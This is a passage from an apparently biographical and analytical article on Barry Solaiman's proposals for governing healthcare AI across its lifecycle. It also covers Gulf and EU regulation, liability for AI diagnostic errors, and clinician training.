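In November 2024 he published an article on generative AI and decision-making in mental health, which HBKU lists under the *International Journal of Law and Psychiatry*. Psychiatry is a difficult setting for such tools because illness may affect a patient's ability to consent or recognise bad advice. Solaiman had explained Qatar's mental health law to clinicians in 2021, so he already knew the legal side of the problem. In 2025 he cited harmful AI recommendations that may have increased some users' risk of suicide.

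The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on regulating AI in health in 2023. Solaiman belongs to its working group on the subject, but his biographies give no date for his joining or details of his contribution, so it is unclear whether he helped write the guidance. He has since criticised it for being mainly technical and including no way for patients to seek redress.

In 2025, Solaiman received a British Council award for graduates of British universities. HBKU reported that he won for research across AI, medicine and law, and that the judges look for distinguished careers in science and sustainability and for evidence of impact.

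His HBKU profile lists a 2025–2027 project on using AI to monitor people's health in "smart environments" and recommend care before they ask for it. Z. Shah leads it, and Solaiman is one of three other principal investigators. The subject is close to that of his first AI article, which was about caring for patients outside the hospital. It is unclear whether he is still involved in the project since leaving HBKU.

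## His proposal for governing healthcare AI and his view of liability

The Qatari guidelines are for researchers developing AI. Solaiman's larger proposal, the True Lifecycle Approach (TLA), covers a system from the laboratory to the ward. He and several co-authors, including Mohammed Ghaly, introduced it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and he expanded it that December in *From Bench to Bedside*. Solaiman defines it as a comprehensive framework for governing healthcare AI, including AI for administration, that builds in patient protections from medical law and bioethics throughout.

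The TLA came from a 2024 comparison by Solaiman, Bashir and Dieng of how Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) governed healthcare AI. They found that each country had concentrated on a different stage, and the TLA combines the three efforts.

| Phase | Gulf example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Qatar's research guidelines | Non-binding |
| Market approval | The Saudi Food and Drug Authority's guidance on AI medical devices, known as MDS-G010 | Mostly advice, linked to binding device law |
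| Use in practice | AI policies in Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Binding, with penalties |

### A diagnostic tool in all three phases

A team in Doha might develop a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, a company might sell it in Saudi Arabia, and a hospital in Dubai might use it.

In Doha, the team works through the Qatari checklist. If most of the program's training photographs came from Qatari citizens at one clinic, the team would note the gap and could test the program on other residents.

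At the Saudi stage, software that the manufacturer intends for detecting or diagnosing disease is a medical device, so the company needs marketing authorisation. It submits the usual device file, which includes design information, a risk–benefit analysis, and instructions in English and Arabic. It also needs clinical evidence that the program's output is associated with the disease, that the software processes images correctly, and that the results serve their purpose in real patients. Under the guidance, manufacturers should show that the software performs well across populations and sites, and the Doha records would help with that. The company must keep monitoring the program after the sale.

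Solaiman (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia*, concluded that the Saudi guidance was probably not binding in itself, because it sets no sanctions, but that it refers to device law that is binding. Manufacturers may therefore struggle to tell an offence from a lapse in good practice. He also noted that the guidance never defines "user", so it is unclear whether some provisions protect patients or only the staff who operate the device.

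He still prefers the Saudi model to the American one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many AI devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. He cites Muehlematter and colleagues, who found that about a third of the AI devices cleared this way between 2019 and 2021 had relied on a comparison with a device that did not use AI. One AI tool that examined brain tissue on CT scans was compared with a tool for assessing breast abnormalities on MRI.

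Dubai's policy applies to healthcare providers, insurers, drug manufacturers, researchers and developers. The developer, the hospital and the doctors must agree who is accountable for the program's outputs. They must also disclose which data sets the program used and what part the clinician plays in the final decision. Users must be able to challenge significant decisions. If the program misses a case, the hospital reports it to the Dubai Health Authority, which can carry out audits and impose sanctions. Investigators could then consult the Doha records to see whether the developers knew about the gap in their data.

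Solaiman expects each phase to make the next one easier. That is plausible, but he assembled the sequence from three countries' rules and reports no system that has gone through all of it. In 2024 he declined to judge how well the Saudi rules worked because there was too little experience with them.

### The test of bed-management software

In an essay for WISE's education initiative *Beyond the Hype*, Solaiman warns that the many hospital AI programs that do not diagnose patients still affect care. His examples of these "grey zone" uses are triage, staff scheduling and bed management.

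Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts when patients will go home, to help managers plan beds. The software was trained on old records in which migrant labourers often left early because they could not afford to miss work, so it predicts early discharge for similar patients. If busy staff begin to plan around those dates, a patient could go home too soon and be harmed.

Qatar's guidelines would apply during development. Dubai's policy would apply in the hospital, because it covers "all AI solutions for healthcare". The gap is at the approval stage, where a manufacturer could say that its product manages beds rather than illness and would probably need no authorisation under the Saudi definition.

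Solaiman acknowledged this gap in the Diplomatic Courier, where he accepted that the Saudi guidance does not cover all healthcare AI and said regulators should have broader powers over tools that need no approval. But he did not say where those powers should end. A regulator that had to approve every staff rota program would have little time to assess retinal scanners, and by his own account the EU already has too few organisations to assess medical devices. One solution would be to regulate programs by how they could affect patients, whatever their label. Software that influences discharge might then need a light check, while software that orders bed linen would need none. Without a test like this, the TLA's middle phase is not much wider than existing device law.

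### The argument and its weak points

Solaiman starts from the premise that patient protections are largely universal. The United States, the EU and China disagree about how far to regulate AI, but in all three, doctors should obtain consent, keep confidences and avoid harming patients. He also cites the international right to health, which applies without discrimination. If he is right, one framework could suit countries with very different politics.

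There is less agreement on the specific rules. Solaiman notes that consent in the West centres on the individual, while in China and the Middle East families may take part in the decision or make it themselves. A right to refuse AI would work differently if a patient's son could exercise it. Countries can use shared principles to decide which subjects to cover, but each would still have to write much of the content itself.

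He also argues that AI is hard to regulate under laws made for simpler devices. Device rules have usually assumed a locked algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm can change after approval as it learns from new data, so a hospital may end up using one that behaves differently from the version the regulator approved. The black-box problem he had described with Bloom makes regulation harder still.

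*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026) describes devices that change through planned updates, recalibration or drift, rather than by learning continuously at the bedside. Constant learning is difficult partly because doctors often find out only much later whether a diagnosis was right. Regulators can already handle planned updates through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer tells the regulator in advance what it will change, how it will test the change and what effect it expects. Solaiman calls these plans "quite innovative".

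Drift is harder to manage because nobody plans it, and it can affect locked algorithms too. The retinal program might become less accurate when the hospital buys a new camera, even if the program itself never changes. The premise holds, but it supports monitoring all medical AI, whether or not it adapts.

His most contentious premise is that existing lifecycle schemes leave out patients' rights and redress. He extends his criticism of the WHO guidance to the FDA's approach and the EU AI Act, although all three call for oversight after a product goes on sale. The FDA, for instance, collects reports of device problems in a public database, but researchers found that more than 90 per cent of the reports on AI devices were labelled "malfunction", which revealed little about how serious the problems were. Under the AI Act, a patient can complain to a market surveillance authority and may be entitled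 to an explanation of a decision, but Solaiman sees little connection between these rights and patients' rights in healthcare.

A device regulator could reply that consent and malpractice are matters for other bodies. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, and a right missing from its rules may exist elsewhere in American law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) presents the European system more favourably, as one in which the Act replaces one-off approval with continuous assurance. The paper combines the Act's duties with those in EU laws on devices, privacy and health data. This may help a compliance department, but an injured patient would still have to work out which law to use and whom to approach.

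Solaiman suggests adding an AI bill of rights to the patient charters that many countries already have. Patients could ask how AI was used, opt out where a suitable human alternative existed, and complain to a hospital AI committee. He also draws on a proposal by Cohen and colleagues for an appeals process in which a human expert reviews important AI decisions. These are the most useful parts of the TLA for patients because they would give someone who doubts a diagnosis a definite next step.

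Solaiman discusses the proposal's limits in the third part of the article. Reviews in the research phase could duplicate the work of ethics committees. Suitable experts are scarce even in the wealthy Gulf, and extra governance could worsen inequities in poorer countries. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) recommends combining American flexibility with European accountability and raises a similar concern about the cost of monitoring and documentation.

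He also cites the legal scholar Calvin Ho, who bases his support for lifecycle regulation on a human right to share in scientific progress but warns that such regulation can become too bureaucratic and intrude on research. The danger is greater outside the Gulf. Solaiman concedes that his examples work partly because Gulf countries have compact health systems and strong central coordination, whereas the United States and the EU have more organisations to coordinate and more existing rules.

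His answer is to apply the TLA proportionately. Countries could reduce the paperwork by adding its checks to reviews they already carry out. But a country that trimmed every phase to suit its existing institutions could end up with much the same patchwork he criticises.

Solaiman calls the TLA "the first comprehensive proposal" to cover the full lifecycle with health law and ethics at its heart. His claim to be first depends largely on that legal and ethical focus. He acknowledges that in 2020 Gerke and colleagues wanted regulators to look beyond the product to the whole system of care, and that Hassan and colleagues proposed a framework running from concept to long-term use. His main additions are the central role he gives health law and his detailed Gulf examples. He accepts that others may reject the proposal and says he wants to start a debate.

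### When AI misses something

Solaiman explained his view of liability to BMJ Future Health using the example of a patient who is harmed when a doctor's AI tool misses something. In most countries today, he said, the doctor and the employing hospital are responsible. He does not think this will last if employers require doctors to use AI or if AI comes to set the standard of care, the level of skill courts use to judge whether a clinician was negligent. "Tort law doesn't deal with this yet," he said.

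Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to use a program on every chest scan. The program marks one scan as clear, she agrees, and a tumour goes untreated. If competent colleagues would also have relied on the program, a court might find that she met the standard of care. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but if she was not negligent, that claim against the hospital would fail too. The patient could sue the developer, but would have to prove a defect in a program whose reasoning is opaque.

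American patients might face a further obstacle in the "learned intermediary" principle, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. Solaiman cites Nicholson Price, who has questioned whether the principle still makes sense when doctors cannot understand all the technology they use.

If AI regularly outperformed clinicians, courts might have to decide whether following its advice had become the standard of care. If they decided it had, a doctor who wrongly overruled the program would have a weak defence, while one who followed a bad recommendation might have a good one. Adaptive algorithms make this harder because the program may have changed since the day of the scan, and a court would need to know what it would have recommended then.

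Tort law can help the patient more than Solaiman's remark suggests. The hospital may itself have been negligent, for example by choosing a poorly tested program, ignoring complaints about it or failing to train staff. A negligence claim would be stronger because the hospital required the radiologist to use the program. The patient may have someone to sue, but the case would be expensive and hard to predict.

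*From scanner to scalpel* (2026), a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers may share responsibility for an error, and recommends assigning their duties across the AI lifecycle. Dubai similarly requires an agreement on accountability. Such an agreement can settle who pays among the companies and the hospital, but not what they owe the patient. It would at least help with Solaiman's worry about patients "not knowing who to turn to".

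In an article for the *Medical Law Review*, Solaiman and Abeer Malik, the former HBKU student, asked how EU law would affect the relationship between doctors and patients. Western medicine has moved from paternalism, in which the doctor decides, towards patient autonomy. They thought AI could give patients more autonomy, return control to doctors, or leave both with less control as private companies took over more of the decision-making. They argued that flaws in the AI Act's risk-based approach could lead to this third outcome. In the radiologist's case, for example, the hospital has required her to use a company's product, and the patient may not know about it.

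Solaiman and Malik doubted that two proposed liability directives would make up for the Act's flaws. The European Commission withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The other, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases, which could help the radiologist's patient. It is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

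### EU law after the May 2026 agreement

The AI Act classes most AI medical devices as high-risk. Their manufacturers must manage risks, check their data and design for human oversight, as well as follow the EU's medical device rules. In December 2025, the month Solaiman's article came out, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act. Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices* explains that the proposal would have let the Commission add similar requirements to device law later.

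On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on changes to the Act that did not include that exemption. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reported that Parliament had wanted to move the AI requirements into device law but that the Council, which preferred parallel rules, prevailed. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The changes removed only machinery from the direct scope of those rules.

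Solaiman's account of two parallel regimes therefore remains correct, but the high-risk duties he discussed will not apply to medical devices for well over a year. The amendments also do little to address his main complaint, because they mostly change deadlines and compliance duties and give injured patients no new route to compensation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time, but she criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems.

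The exemption may still return through a separate reform of device law. Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the approved text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law.

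Solaiman wrote that the Act's protections have "little relevance to health care", but he may find that he undervalued them if the exemption passes. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte argue that patients would lose the most without these protections, which include checks for bias between population groups and for reliability after a device enters use. These checks do not compensate anyone, but they could prevent some of the injuries that lead to claims.

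The Act requires hospitals to ensure that the people overseeing an AI device have the necessary competence, training and authority, as Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains. Current device law has no such requirement. The radiologist could cite the Act's requirement if her employer had told her to use the program without teaching her when to distrust it.

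### Training clinicians and lawyers

In the WISE essay, published in December 2025, Solaiman argued that good legal frameworks would achieve little unless doctors, lawyers, engineers and regulators knew how to apply them. He wanted health and engineering students to learn law, ethics and data skills early, and educators to teach them about AI that is not a medical device. He also wanted people to keep learning after they qualify, because the technology changes, and lawyers to learn to evaluate what an algorithm recommends.

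A Saudi study offers some support. *Assessing Clinicians’ Legal Concerns and the Need for a Regulatory Framework* (2025) reports that more than 58 per cent of the healthcare professionals surveyed were unfamiliar with AI's legal implications. One participant used AI tools occasionally but had received no legal guidance on them. The survey measured what people said they knew, so it does not show that courses would make care safer.

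Training would be especially useful for tools that no regulator approves. A nurse who had learned about administrative AI might notice that a bed-management program kept suggesting early discharge for the same group of patients. She would still need someone at the hospital with the authority to investigate, which is the role Solaiman intends for an AI committee.
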